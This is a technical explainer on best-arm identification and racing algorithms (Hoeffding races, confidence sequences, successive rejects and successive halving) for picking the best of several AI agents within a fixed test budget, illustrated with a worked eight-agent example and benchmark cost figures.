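# Best-arm identification and racing algorithms for comparing many AI agents on a limited test budget

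## What is being decided when many agents compete for a limited number of test runs?

Best-arm identification is the statistical problem of finding the best of several options when the only way to learn about an option is to try it, each trial uses part of a limited budget, and chance affects each result. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payout rates and wants to know which one pays best. In AI testing, the options are agents, which here means complete systems, each made up of a language model, its prompt, its tools and the program that connects them (its scaffold).

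A developer who must choose among eight agents gives them tasks with a checkable result, such as a software bug to fix, and counts the successes. A run is one scored attempt by one agent at one task. Bandit papers call the agent an "arm" and the run a "pull". The budget is a limit on the total number of runs, or their total price, across all agents.

The obvious plan, called uniform allocation, gives every agent the same number of runs, so an agent that fails nearly everything gets as many as one that is close to first place. Adaptive methods use the early results to move runs towards the close contenders. A race, for example, tests all agents side by side and drops each one when the results show it is worse than another. How many runs this can save depends on how much pass rates vary by chance and on what the developer wants to find out.

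### Why a pass rate from a few runs is uncertain

An agent's true pass rate is the share of runs it would pass if someone tested it without limit on tasks of the same kind. Nobody ever observes this rate directly. An agent with a true pass rate of 70% passes 14 out of 20 runs on average, but in nearly a quarter of such tests it passes 12 or fewer (60% or less), and in nearly another quarter it passes 16 or more (80% or more).

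The standard error measures the typical size of this chance error. For pass/fail results it is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of runs. Statisticians call this the binomial standard error. For p = 0.70 it is about 10 percentage points with 20 runs, 5 points with 80 runs and 2.6 points with 300. The observed rate falls within one standard error of the true rate about two times in three, and within two standard errors about 95 times in 100. Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many runs. Most of what follows about budgets comes from that one fact.

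Comparing two agents is harder than measuring one because both scores contain error. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two agents that each score near 70% on 300 runs, it is about 3.7 percentage points.

The chance comes partly from which tasks the agent gets and partly from the agent itself. An example of the second kind occurs on GAIA, a set of 466 questions for testing general assistants (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023). An agent answering these questions searches the live web and chains many steps together, so, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out, it can pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next.

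*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) defines the target more narrowly, as a model's average score on a fixed benchmark, so nothing is left to estimate once the model has answered every question. That is reasonable if the benchmark itself is what matters, but a developer who wants to know how an agent will do on next month's tasks is still uncertain after the agent has answered every question.

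Many differences between agents on published leaderboards could be due to chance. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that tests agents with one common program, uses the 165 questions in GAIA's public validation set. The top two agents on its *GAIA Benchmark* page score 64.85% and 64.24%, a difference of one question. The standard error of each score is nearly four percentage points.

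Larger differences can be inconclusive too. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalysed HAL's records and found two software agents whose scores differed by 14.6 points, or seven of 48 shared tasks. After allowing for the many pairs they compared, they could not statistically distinguish this difference from chance. On AssistantBench, with 33 tasks, they could not separate any pair among 32 configurations. On USACO, with 307 tasks, about 22% of pairs remained unresolved. The agents in these pairs may still differ in quality, but there were too few runs to tell.

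### What the runs cost

More runs would settle many of these comparisons. The developer would pay for them if the test were a multiple-choice quiz, but agent runs cost more because an agent may make dozens of model calls on one task, each with a long record of its earlier steps as input.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering 9 models and 9 benchmarks. The average was $1.84 per run, but costs varied widely between agents. Running one agent on the 165 GAIA questions cost between $7.80 and $1,686. The $1,686 agent scored 57.6%, while another that cost $122 scored 64.2%, so price is a poor guide to which agents should get the runs. Kapoor and colleagues left one model out of a web-navigation benchmark because they expected the evaluation to cost about $20,000.

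Later figures are of the same order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a total of about $46,000 for 242 complete evaluations on HAL. Its median for GAIA is $140 and its maximum is $2,829, before any discount for input cached by the provider. Other papers, including one by Tolochinsky and colleagues, repeat the $2,829 figure, but the highest GAIA cost in HAL's own paper is the $1,686 given above. For software engineering, *EarlyEval* (2026) estimates that a single pass over SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and that a pass over SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model in its comparison.

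All such prices are rough. Srinivasan and Menzies recomputed one HAL evaluation from its token counts and got $41.76, where the leaderboard had published $489.29. The discrepancy came from the accounting for cached input. Even the lower prices add up quickly across dozens of candidates, and nearly all of them cover only a single attempt per task. HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists one evaluation for each of its 23 agents. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the whole leaderboard had grown to 26,597 runs by April 2026. That is about a fifth more than in the original paper, while halving every standard error would have taken four times the original number.

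### Eight agents and 2,400 runs

A made-up example, which later sections also use, shows how well uniform allocation works. Agents 1 to 8 have true pass rates of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30, in that order, but the developer doesn't know the order. The budget is 2,400 runs, or about $4,400 at HAL's average price, so uniform allocation gives each agent 300 runs.

With 300 runs each, Agent 1's standard error is 2.65 points and Agent 2's is 2.75 points, so the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points. The true difference is 5 points, or 1.3 standard errors. About 90% of a normal curve's area lies above −1.3 standard errors, so Agent 1 comes out ahead in about 90% of tests, and in about 10% the developer spends the whole budget and ranks Agent 2 first.

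Whether 90% is good enough depends on the goal, and "comparing agents" can refer to any of four goals.

Naming the best agent is best-arm identification in the strict sense. Only Agent 1 is correct, so picking Agent 2 is as much an error as picking Agent 8. Uniform allocation succeeds about 90% of the time, and nearly all the risk of error comes from Agent 2.

*Naming an agent that is nearly best.* If any agent within 5 percentage points of the best is acceptable, Agent 2 is also a right answer, and the same 2,400 runs succeed more than 99% of the time. This is often the more sensible goal for a developer who just wants a good agent. The usual measure is simple regret, which is the true pass rate of the best agent minus that of the agent selected. Picking Agent 2 gives a simple regret of 0.05, and picking Agent 8 gives 0.40. Averaged over many repetitions of the uniform test, simple regret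 is about half a percentage point. Srinivasan and Menzies use a criterion close to this goal. They count a selection as successful if the full data cannot distinguish the selected agent from the best affordable one, and they report exact-best selection separately. Their criterion is too easy to meet on a small benchmark. If 33 tasks cannot distinguish any of the agents, every affordable choice counts as a success.

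*Ranking the leaders.* Someone who publishes a leaderboard, or wants a backup in case the winner proves too slow, needs to rank several agents. This means comparing more pairs of agents with similar performance, and any of those pairs could end up in the wrong order. Uniform allocation ranks the top three agents correctly about 70% of the time, and all eight only about half the time.

Uniform allocation works well when the developer wants an accurate pass rate for every agent, good or bad. It gives each pass rate a margin of error of between 5 and 6 percentage points (two standard errors either way). Moving runs away from the weak agents would make their pass rates less accurate.

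Ndzomga offers some evidence that estimating agents' scores is harder than ranking them. He tried to reconstruct full leaderboards from subsets of their tasks. With the best selection of tasks, 90% of agent pairs were in the right order even in the hardest condition. The subsets predicted the actual scores much less well, explaining 90% of the variation in the easiest condition but only 54% in the worst. His conclusion that most practical uses need only the ranking seems right for choosing a model, but it is wrong for anyone who must report how often an agent fails.

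Best-arm identification gives up the fourth goal to do better at the first. It leaves only rough estimates of the losing agents' scores. The winner's measured score also tends to be too high, because picking the highest score favours agents that were lucky in their test runs (the winner's curse).

### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

Any adaptive test needs rules for which agent to run next, when to stop, and which agent to name as the best. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) defines a strategy as these three rules and distinguishes two settings by what the tester holds constant.

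In the fixed-confidence setting, the tester chooses a maximum error probability, δ, and keeps testing until the results justify naming a winner at that level. With δ = 0.05, the method must name the best agent at least 95% of the time, whatever the true pass rates are. The number of runs varies, and a good method keeps the average low. In the fixed-budget setting, the tester chooses the number of runs, and a good method makes the probability of error as small as possible within that budget.

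Most developers have a fixed budget, since their money runs out at a known point. Fixed confidence offers a guarantee but doesn't limit the number of runs. If two agents are almost equally good, the test goes on for a very long time, and if they are exactly equal, no number of runs can justify preferring one. The standard remedy is to accept any agent within a set tolerance of the best, such as 2 points, which turns the problem into the second of the four goals.

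### Gap and hardness

Agents are harder to separate when their true pass rates are close. An agent's gap is the best agent's true pass rate minus its own, so Agent 2 has a gap of 0.05 and Agent 8 a gap of 0.40. An agent can be distinguished from the best only when the standard error is small compared with its gap. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the number of runs required is proportional to one divided by the squared gap. Agent 2 therefore needs 64 times as many runs as Agent 8.

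Adding this quantity up over all agents gives the hardness, H:

H = sum over all agents of 1/(gap)².

The best agent's gap to itself is zero, which would make H infinite. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore set its gap equal to the runner-up's. This makes sense because telling the two apart takes about as many runs of the best agent as of the runner-up.

A variant, H2, replaces the sum with a maximum. Order the agents from best to worst, divide each agent's rank i by its squared gap, and take the largest result:

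H2 = maximum over ranks i ≥ 2 of i/(gap of the i-th agent)².

Intuitively, before a tester can drop the i-th best agent, the top i agents each need enough runs to reveal the gap between that agent and the best one. H2 appears in the guarantees for methods that eliminate agents in stages, such as successive halving, which repeatedly discards the weaker half.

| Agent | True pass rate | Gap | 1/gap² | Rank/gap² |
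|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 (runner-up's) | 400 | – |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 400 | 800 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 44.4 | 177.8 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 25 | 125 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 16 | 96 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 11.1 | 77.8 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 6.25 | 50 |
| | | | **H ≈ 1,003** | **H2 = 800** |

Uniform allocation has to treat all eight agents as if each were as close to the top as Agent 2, so its corresponding figure is eight divided by the smallest squared gap, 8/0.05² = 3,200, more than three times H. It wastes runs on Agents 4 to 8, which get 1,500 of the 2,400 runs but contribute only about 103 of the 1,003 total in the table's fourth column. Agents 1 and 2 contribute 800.

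Suppose someone who knew the gaps divided the 2,400 runs in proportion to that column. Agents 1 and 2 would get 957 runs each, Agent 3 would get 239, and Agent 8 would get 15. The chance of naming the best agent would rise from about 90% to about 98%. Nobody knows the gaps beforehand, so adaptive methods are designed to approach this allocation by estimating the gaps during testing.

H measures the difficulty of the problem. The number of runs needed is H multiplied by a factor that grows as the permitted error shrinks, so the position of 2,400 between 1,003 and 3,200 doesn't show whether 2,400 runs are enough. Definitions of H also differ. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) leaves the best agent out of the sum, which gives about 603 here. It also states that H2 never exceeds H, which is true in this example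 only if the best agent's 400 is included.

The saving also depends on having several agents, some of them clearly worse. With only two agents, none can be dropped while the comparison continues, and Kaufmann and colleagues show that for pass/fail results equal sampling is then nearly optimal in most cases. A developer comparing last month's agent with this month's can still save runs by stopping early, but dividing the runs unequally would help little.

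### Three origins of the method

Statisticians were the first to study this problem. They have worked on it since the 1950s under the name of ranking and selection, with applications such as choosing among crop varieties or medical treatments. Robert Bechhofer and two co-authors summarised the early work in a 1968 monograph, which dealt mostly with fixed confidence and equal sampling. Edward Paulson had already gone further in 1964 with a procedure that discards options one after another and samples the remaining ones equally. This is the basic form of what was first called a race thirty years later.

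Abraham Wald showed in 1945 that a test which may stop at any point needs, on average, only about a quarter of the observations that a fixed-length test needs for the same small error probability. His comparison assumes that the tester already knows both averages and only has to find out which option has which. Kaufmann and colleagues show that, for two options with normally distributed results, the advantage disappears when the averages are unknown. They are always unknown with agents, so Wald's factor of four doesn't reliably predict how many test runs a race will save.

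In machine learning, work on this problem began as a way to save computing time. Oded Maron and Andrew Moore introduced "Hoeffding races" in 1994 to choose among many learning models. Testing every model on every held-out data point took too long, so they tested all models on the same points in parallel and dropped a model once its lowest plausible error was higher than another model's highest plausible error. Their problem was much like that of a developer with a benchmark and a long list of agents, except that each test on a data point took almost no computing time.

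The third line of work came from the bandit problem, which William Thompson posed in 1933 with medical trials in mind. In the classical form, a gambler choosing among slot machines wants to win as much as possible while learning which are best, so every pull of a poor machine is a loss. During the 2000s researchers began to study the learning separately from the winnings and called this pure exploration. Carpentier and Locatelli credit the fixed-confidence version to papers by Even-Dar and colleagues in 2002 and by Mannor and Tsitsiklis in 2004, and the fixed-budget version to Bubeck and colleagues in 2009 and Audibert and Bubeck in 2010.

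The distinction matters in practice because strategies designed to maximise winnings do poorly on simple regret, as Bubeck and colleagues proved in 2011. A gambler who wants to win soon plays the apparent favourite nearly all the time and rarely returns to the runner-up. But telling Agent 1 from Agent 2 in the example above takes about the same number of runs of each. A developer who borrows a bandit algorithm from online advertising, where every click earns money, will therefore probably get one that is poorly suited to identifying the best agent.

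Researchers have since applied the pure exploration version of the problem to language models. Tolochinsky and colleagues treat each model as an arm and each evaluation on a benchmark question as a pull, and try to identify the best of 1,000 models within a fixed number of model calls.

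## How does a Hoeffding race decide that an agent can be dropped?

The tester in a race has to distinguish agents that are worse from agents that have only been unlucky so far. Dropping agents too readily will sometimes eliminate the best one, but waiting for overwhelming evidence saves few runs. Maron and Moore decided when to drop an agent using an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963.

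### Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose an agent makes t independent runs, each with a score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the observed average is more than ε away from the true one:

P(|observed − true| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2tε²).

After 100 runs, for example, the probability that the observed pass rate is more than 15 points off is at most 2·exp(−4.5), or 2.2%. For an agent with a true pass rate of 70%, the actual probability is only about 0.1%. The inequality is loose because it assumes only that the runs are independent and the scores have known limits. The distribution of scores can have any shape.

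To get an interval from the inequality, set the right-hand side equal to a permitted error probability δ and solve for ε:

ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2t)),

where log is the natural logarithm. This is the interval's radius, the distance from the observed rate to either limit. With δ = 0.05 and 100 runs it is 13.6 points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, has a radius of about 9 points for an agent near 70%.

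### The race step by step

In *Hoeffding Races*, Maron and Moore compared models by prediction error, so lower scores were better. The procedure below is adapted for pass rates, where the reverse is true.

1. Pick a task at random and run every surviving agent on it.
2. Update each agent's observed pass rate, then add and subtract the radius to get its upper and lower limits.
3. Drop any agent whose upper limit is below another agent's lower limit.
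4. Repeat until one agent is left, the tasks run out, or the radius is so small that the remaining differences don't matter.

After 100 runs each, the leading agent has passed 70%, so its confidence limits are 56.4% and 83.6%. An agent that has passed 40% is dropped because its upper limit, 53.6%, is below the leader's lower limit. An agent at 45% stays because its upper limit is 58.6%. All surviving agents have had the same number of runs, so they have the same radius, 13.6 points, and the rule drops any agent that trails the leader by more than twice that, about 27 points.

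Maron and Moore tried this on six prediction problems, with a permitted error of 1%. They compared it with brute force, which tests every model on every data point. Most of their models predicted an outcome from the most similar stored examples, and differed in how many examples they used and how they averaged them.

| Problem | Test points | Models at start | Models left | Tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
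| Robot juggling | 972 | 95 | 6 | 83% |
| Cooling load of a building | 2,444 | 189 | 40 | 74% |
| Artificial data with jumps | 500 | 95 | 29 | 47% |
| Electricity pricing | 210 | 95 | 48 | 34% |
| Protein structure | 4,965 | 95 | 60 | 26% |
| Pool shots | 259 | 95 | 75 | 10% |

The survivors always included the model that brute force picked. But no race produced a single winner, and the races saved little when many models performed about equally well. Three years later, Maron and Moore described a larger application in *The Racing Algorithm*. They selected a model for labelling tissue in brain scans with 69% of the tests that brute force would have used, and estimated that this saved hundreds of hours of computing.

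Most of the six problems involved predicting a number, so the errors had no natural maximum. Maron and Moore estimated one from the data as the race went on, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for error in that estimate. Pass/fail runs avoid the problem because their scores are always between 0 and 1.

### Why an ordinary interval fails when the tester keeps checking

Maron and Moore themselves pointed out a flaw in the radius given above. The probability δ applies to one agent at one check, but a race relies on every agent's interval after every run.

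Ordinary 95% intervals have the same flaw. At any single check, such an interval misses the true rate about 5% of the time, and the tester checks again after every run. A dropped agent never returns, so one miss can be enough to eliminate an agent wrongly. For normally distributed results, the chance of at least one miss is about 14% over five equally spaced checks, 37% over 100 and 53% over 1,000. The risk also grows with the number of agents. With eight independent intervals, the chance that at least one misses is 34% at the first check.

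Using 3 standard errors instead of 1.96 only delays the failure. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the error in a running average keeps returning to about √(2·log log t) standard errors, where t is the number of observations. This level grows extremely slowly but without limit, so it eventually exceeds any fixed multiple. A race with ordinary intervals would therefore sooner or later drop one of two equally good agents.

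Companies that compare two versions of a web page have the same problem when they check results as they arrive and stop at the first significant difference. The lecture notes *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits, Pure Exploration* (Jamieson, Agnew and Kaftan, 2018) recommend using confidence intervals that hold at all checks simultaneously to prevent this.

### Intervals that hold at every check

The simplest way to build such intervals is the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. It holds however the events are related. Maron and Moore used it to divide the permitted error equally among all models and all checks. With m models and n data points, each interval gets an error allowance of δ/(nm), so the radius becomes √(log(2nm/δ)/(2t)). (The manuscript of their later paper has t rather than 2t in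 the denominator. This makes the intervals wider than necessary but does no other harm.)

An equal division only works if the tester fixes the maximum number of checks beforehand. For a race without a fixed end, the allowance can shrink with each check, in proportion to 1/t². The radius for K agents is then

U(t) = √(log(4Kt²/δ)/(2t)).

With this radius the best agent survives with probability at least 1 − δ, and the proof takes only a few lines. For one agent after t runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives

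P(observed rate is off by more than U(t)) ≤ 2·exp(−2t·U(t)²) = δ/(2Kt²).

Adding this up over every possible number of runs gives a total of less than δ/K for one agent, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, which is less than 2. The total for all K agents is then less than δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its agent's true pass rate at every check.

If every agent's true rate lies between its lower and upper limits, the tester never drops the best agent. The tester drops an agent only when its upper limit is below another agent's lower limit. This can't happen to the best agent, because any other agent's lower limit is no higher than that agent's true rate, which is no higher than the best agent's true rate, which is no higher than the best agent's upper limit.

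The proof requires each agent's own runs to be independent, but it allows dependence between different agents' results. All the agents can therefore run on the same tasks.

Statisticians call a series of intervals like this a confidence sequence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967. Confidence sequences are useful in practice because the stated error probability still holds if the tester stops at any time and for any reason, or decides to continue after seeing the results.

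### How long successive elimination takes

In *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) analysed the race with intervals of this kind and no limit on the number of runs. They called it successive elimination and studied how many runs it takes until only the best agent is left.

Assume again that all the intervals hold. The best agent's observed rate is then at most U(t) below its true rate, and a rival's observed rate is at most U(t) above its own. The observed difference between them is therefore at least the gap minus 2U(t). The tester drops the rival when the observed difference reaches 2U(t), which is certain to have happened once

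gap ≥ 4U(t), or t ≥ (8/gap²)·log(4Kt²/δ).

The number of runs t is on both sides, but on the right it is inside a logarithm, where it matters little. Solving for t gives a number of runs proportional to log(K/(δ·gap))/gap². The total over all agents is then at most

a constant × sum over agents of log(K/(δ·gap))/gap²,

where the sum is the hardness H with a logarithmic factor added to each term. The 1/gap² terms are unavoidable for any method, and later algorithms improved only on the logarithm.

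For ties and near-ties, Even-Dar and colleagues give a version with a tolerance, in which the tester stops once the remaining agents' intervals are narrow enough and picks the agent with the highest observed rate. If every interval contains its agent's true rate, the chosen agent's true rate is at most two radii below the best agent's.

### The eight agents again

The guarantee of four radii covers the worst case, in which the best agent has been unlucky and the rival lucky by the full radius. Typically both observed rates are close to the true ones, and the drop comes when the gap equals two radii. With eight agents and δ = 0.05, the equation to solve is

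gap = 2·√(log(640t²)/(2t)).

| Agent | Gap | Runs when typically dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | 215 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 411 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 618 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1,015 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1,920 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 4,670 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 21,100 |

Agent 1 also needs 21,100 runs, which brings the total to about 51,000. At HAL's average price of $1.84 per run, that would cost about $94,000. (The worst-case figures are 1,015 runs for Agent 8 and about 94,000 for Agent 2.)

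The developer in the example has 2,400 runs, and the race uses 1,720 of them before it drops Agent 8. The remaining 680 give the other seven agents 97 more runs each, so each finishes with 312 runs instead of the 300 it would have had under uniform allocation. This gain is so small that a strict Hoeffding race is hardly worthwhile for this developer.

Even with an unlimited budget, a race doesn't always need fewer runs than uniform allocation. Even-Dar and colleagues also analyse uniform allocation, where the developer chooses a tolerance ε and checks the results only once, at the end. They prove that (2/ε²)·log(2K/δ) runs per agent are enough. For a tolerance of 5 points, that is about 4,600 runs each, or 37,000 in total, compared with 51,000 for the race. But the developer would have to know in advance that 5 points is the right tolerance. Choosing 2 points to be safe would require about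 231,000 runs in total. In a race, the number of runs adjusts to the gaps between agents, so the developer doesn't have to guess them.

### Why the rule is so cautious

About 475 runs each would be enough for Agent 1 to come out ahead of Agent 2 in 95% of tests. After 21,100 runs each, the 5-point gap between them is 11 standard errors, which is much stronger evidence than people normally require. The actual probability that this race drops the best agent is far below 5%.

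Most of the excess comes from checking after every run. At 21,100 runs, the logarithm in the radius is 26.4, of which 19.9 comes from the t² term, which accounts for the repeated checks, 2.1 from the number of agents, and 4.4 from the permitted error. The union bound counts each check as a completely new chance of error, although an agent's average after 10,001 runs is almost the same as after 10,000. Maron and Moore described their bound as extremely pessimistic for this reason.

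Checking less often is an easy improvement. If the developer plans 15 checks in advance and divides the error equally among them, the logarithm is only log(2·8·15/0.05), or 8.5. Agents 1 and 2 then typically separate at the first check after each has had about 6,800 runs, but a bad agent may stay in the race until the next check.

Adding more agents barely increases the number of runs needed to separate the close contenders. With 80 agents instead of eight, separating the top two would take only about 9% more runs of each. Similarly, Maron and Moore found in their robot experiment that they could add many models to the race without much extra work, as long as most of them were clearly bad.

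Comparing two separate intervals also wastes runs. The rule adds the two radii, as if one agent's average were too low and the other's too high, each by its full radius. If the runs are independent, a single interval for the difference between the averages would be narrower by a factor of √2, which would halve the number of runs needed.

### Using the observed variance

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25. A pass rate of 50% has exactly this variance, but a pass rate of 95% has a variance of only 0.0475. An empirical Bernstein bound replaces the maximum with the variance V observed in the runs so far. A standard version for a single check has the radius

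√(2V·log(3/δ)/t) + 3·log(3/δ)/t.

The first term is small when V is small. The second accounts for the chance that the observed variance is misleading, and it shrinks quickly as runs accumulate. *Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing* (Krueger, Panknin and Braun, 2012) credits Mnih and colleagues with bringing these bounds to racing in 2008.

For an agent that passes 95% of its tasks, the Bernstein radius after 1,000 runs is 3.2 points, compared with 4.3 under Hoeffding's inequality (both at δ = 0.05). After only 100 runs, the Bernstein radius is wider, at 18.5 points compared with 13.6, because of its second term. For an agent that passes half its tasks, it is wider even after 1,000 runs. The Bernstein bound is therefore useful on benchmarks that are nearly solved or nearly impossible, if the test is long. The eight agents in the example have pass rates between 30% and 70%, so their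 variances are all at least 0.21, and the developer would gain almost nothing from using it.

Newer versions of the interval remain valid at every check. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, derived one that is tighter than the tightest earlier formula from roughly 500 to 1,000 observations onwards, but looser before that. It also allows the true average to change during the test, and then covers the average of the true rates up to that point. A developer could use this if a provider silently updates a model halfway through, although a race between changing agents is harder to interpret with any interval.

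### Intervals based on the iterated logarithm

The law of the iterated logarithm, which rules out ordinary intervals, also limits how narrow a valid confidence sequence can be. The running average strays from the true mean by about √(2·log log t) standard errors, so the radius can shrink no faster than √(log log t/t). The union bound's radius shrinks more slowly, like √(log t/t). At 21,100 runs, log log t is about 2.3, while the union bound's 2·log t term is 19.9.

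Howard and colleagues give a formula that achieves the best possible rate. For scores between 0 and 1, and with the error divided equally among K agents, it becomes

0.85·√((log log(2t) + 0.72·log(10.4K/δ))/t).

In the example, the new formula would typically let Agent 8 drop out after about 127 runs instead of 215, and the top two would separate after about 8,800 runs each instead of 21,100. The whole race would take about 22,000 runs, less than half as many as before and fewer than the 37,000 for uniform allocation with a known 5-point tolerance. The developer's 2,400 runs would still be too few to find the best agent. The developer would drop Agents 6, 7 and 8 and have about 340 runs for each of the other five.

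The bound that tightens fastest in the long run isn't necessarily the best choice for a real test. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* notes that all the checks share one error allowance, so a sequence that is tighter late must be looser early. Chugg and Ramdas found that the iterated-logarithm version of their own bound helps only at sample sizes larger than many experiments reach. Howard and colleagues advise against the formula above unless a simple expression is essential, and prefer intervals calculated numerically and tuned to the expected length of the test. One of these stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary fixed-sample interval over a very large range of sample sizes. Reaching the same width can therefore take up to four times as many runs, which is a fair estimate of the testing needed for the freedom to check at any time.

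### Races without a strict guarantee

The other way to save runs is to accept assumptions that may be slightly wrong. In *The Racing Algorithm*, Maron and Moore also tested a Bayesian race, which assumes each model's errors are normally distributed and drops a model when the probability that it is better than some rival falls below δ. On the artificial data, the Bayesian race needed 41 times fewer tests than brute force, while the Hoeffding race needed about half as many as brute force. On the other five problems, the Bayesian race needed between two and ten times fewer tests than brute force. It always returned a single model, which was as good as the one brute force found, or very nearly so. But Maron and Moore warned that it sometimes drops good models early when the errors don't fit the assumed distribution.

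The calculation is particularly unsuited to pass/fail results at the start of a race. If one agent passes its first three tasks and another fails all three, both have an observed variance of zero, so the calculated uncertainty in the difference between them is also zero. A developer using this method should require a minimum number of runs, perhaps 30, before dropping any agent.

F-Race compares ranks instead. Birattari and colleagues introduced it in 2002 for tuning search algorithms, and *Using Sequential Statistical Tests for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (Buczak, Groll and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a popular variation on the Hoeffding race. The tester ranks the surviving candidates on each task. Equally good candidates would have about the same average rank, so the tester uses the Friedman test to check whether the ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do,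 the tester compares each candidate with the leader and drops those that rank significantly lower. Otherwise, every candidate stays in for the next task.

Ranks are useful when scores have very different scales from task to task, because one extreme task can't dominate the result. But an agent can rank first on most tasks and still have a lower average score than another agent. Neither point applies to pass/fail scores, because all the agents that pass a task tie, as do all that fail, so the ranks contain the same information as the scores.

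F-Race gives up the protection against repeated checking. The Friedman test's stated error rate holds for a single test on a fixed number of tasks. F-Race repeats the test after each new task without correcting for the repetition, so a 5% test doesn't limit the chance of dropping the best candidate to 5%.

Dropping a good candidate by mistake matters less in iterated racing, which grew out of F-Race. The tester uses the survivors of one race to generate new candidates, for example by making small changes to their settings, and then races those. A developer could search through prompts and tool settings this way. If an early race wrongly drops a good prompt, a similar one may well turn up in a later round, whereas a fixed list of eight agents gets no new candidates to replace one that was wrongly dropped.

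## How do successive rejects and successive halving spend a fixed budget?

A Hoeffding race drops an agent only on strong evidence, so it hardly helped the developer with eight agents and 2,400 runs. Successive rejects and successive halving instead drop agents on a schedule set before the first run. At each scheduled point, the developer drops the agents with the lowest observed pass rates, however small the differences. The test always ends within the budget and produces a winner, but the developer doesn't learn how likely that winner is to be the best agent.

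### Successive rejects

*Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) divides the test of K agents into K − 1 phases and eliminates one agent at the end of each.

1. Run all remaining agents equally often until each reaches the total scheduled for the phase.
2. Drop the agent with the lowest pass rate over all its runs so far. If several tie for last place, choose one of them at random.
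3. Repeat until one agent is left, and name it the winner.

If the budget is B runs and i agents remain, the scheduled total for each of them is

(B − K)/(L·i), rounded up, where L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

L only scales the schedule to fit the budget. For eight agents it is 2.218, so with 2,400 runs, each agent's scheduled total is about 1,079/i when i agents remain. This gives each agent 135 runs while all eight remain and brings the last two to 540 each.

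The division by i comes from the hardness measure H2. With 1,079/i runs per agent, the number of runs times the i-th agent's squared gap equals 1,079/(i/gap²), which is at least 1,079/H2. This minimum holds in every phase, wherever the close rivals are in the ranking.

### Successive halving

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) proposed a schedule with fewer rounds, log₂K rounded up to a whole number.

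1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds.
2. In each round, divide that round's runs equally among the remaining agents.
3. Drop the worse half. If the number of agents is odd, keep the larger half.
4. After the last round, name the one agent left.

Because the number of agents halves while the budget per round stays the same, each survivor gets twice as many runs as in the round before. Every agent needs at least one run in the first round, so the smallest possible budget for K agents is K·log₂K, or 24 runs for eight agents. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii, 2024) gives any runs left over from rounding to the last two agents.

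With 1,000 agents, successive halving takes 10 rounds, while successive rejects takes 999 phases. Runs within a halving round don't depend on each other's results, so the developer can launch them all at once. If the computing system requires a batch size that doesn't match the rounds, a batch may contain the end of one round and the start of the next. Koyamada and colleagues handle this by finishing one agent's runs before starting another's, so that some agents already have complete results when the next round begins. They prove that the winner is the same as without batches if there are at least 4·log₂K batches for K agents and the budget is sufficient for ordinary halving. For the eight agents, that means 12 batches of 200 runs.

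### The eight agents with 2,400 runs

Halving takes three rounds of 800 runs each. All eight agents get 100 runs each in the first round, four get another 200 each in the second, and two get another 400 each in the third.

| Agent | Runs under successive rejects | Runs under halving | Runs under uniform allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to leave | 135 | 100 | 300 |
| Second | 155 | 100 | 300 |
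| Third | 180 | 100 | 300 |
| Fourth | 216 | 100 | 300 |
| Fifth | 270 | 300 | 300 |
| Sixth | 360 | 300 | 300 |
| Runner-up | 540 | 700 | 300 |
| Winner | 540 | 700 | 300 |
| **Total** | **2,396** | **2,400** | **2,400** |

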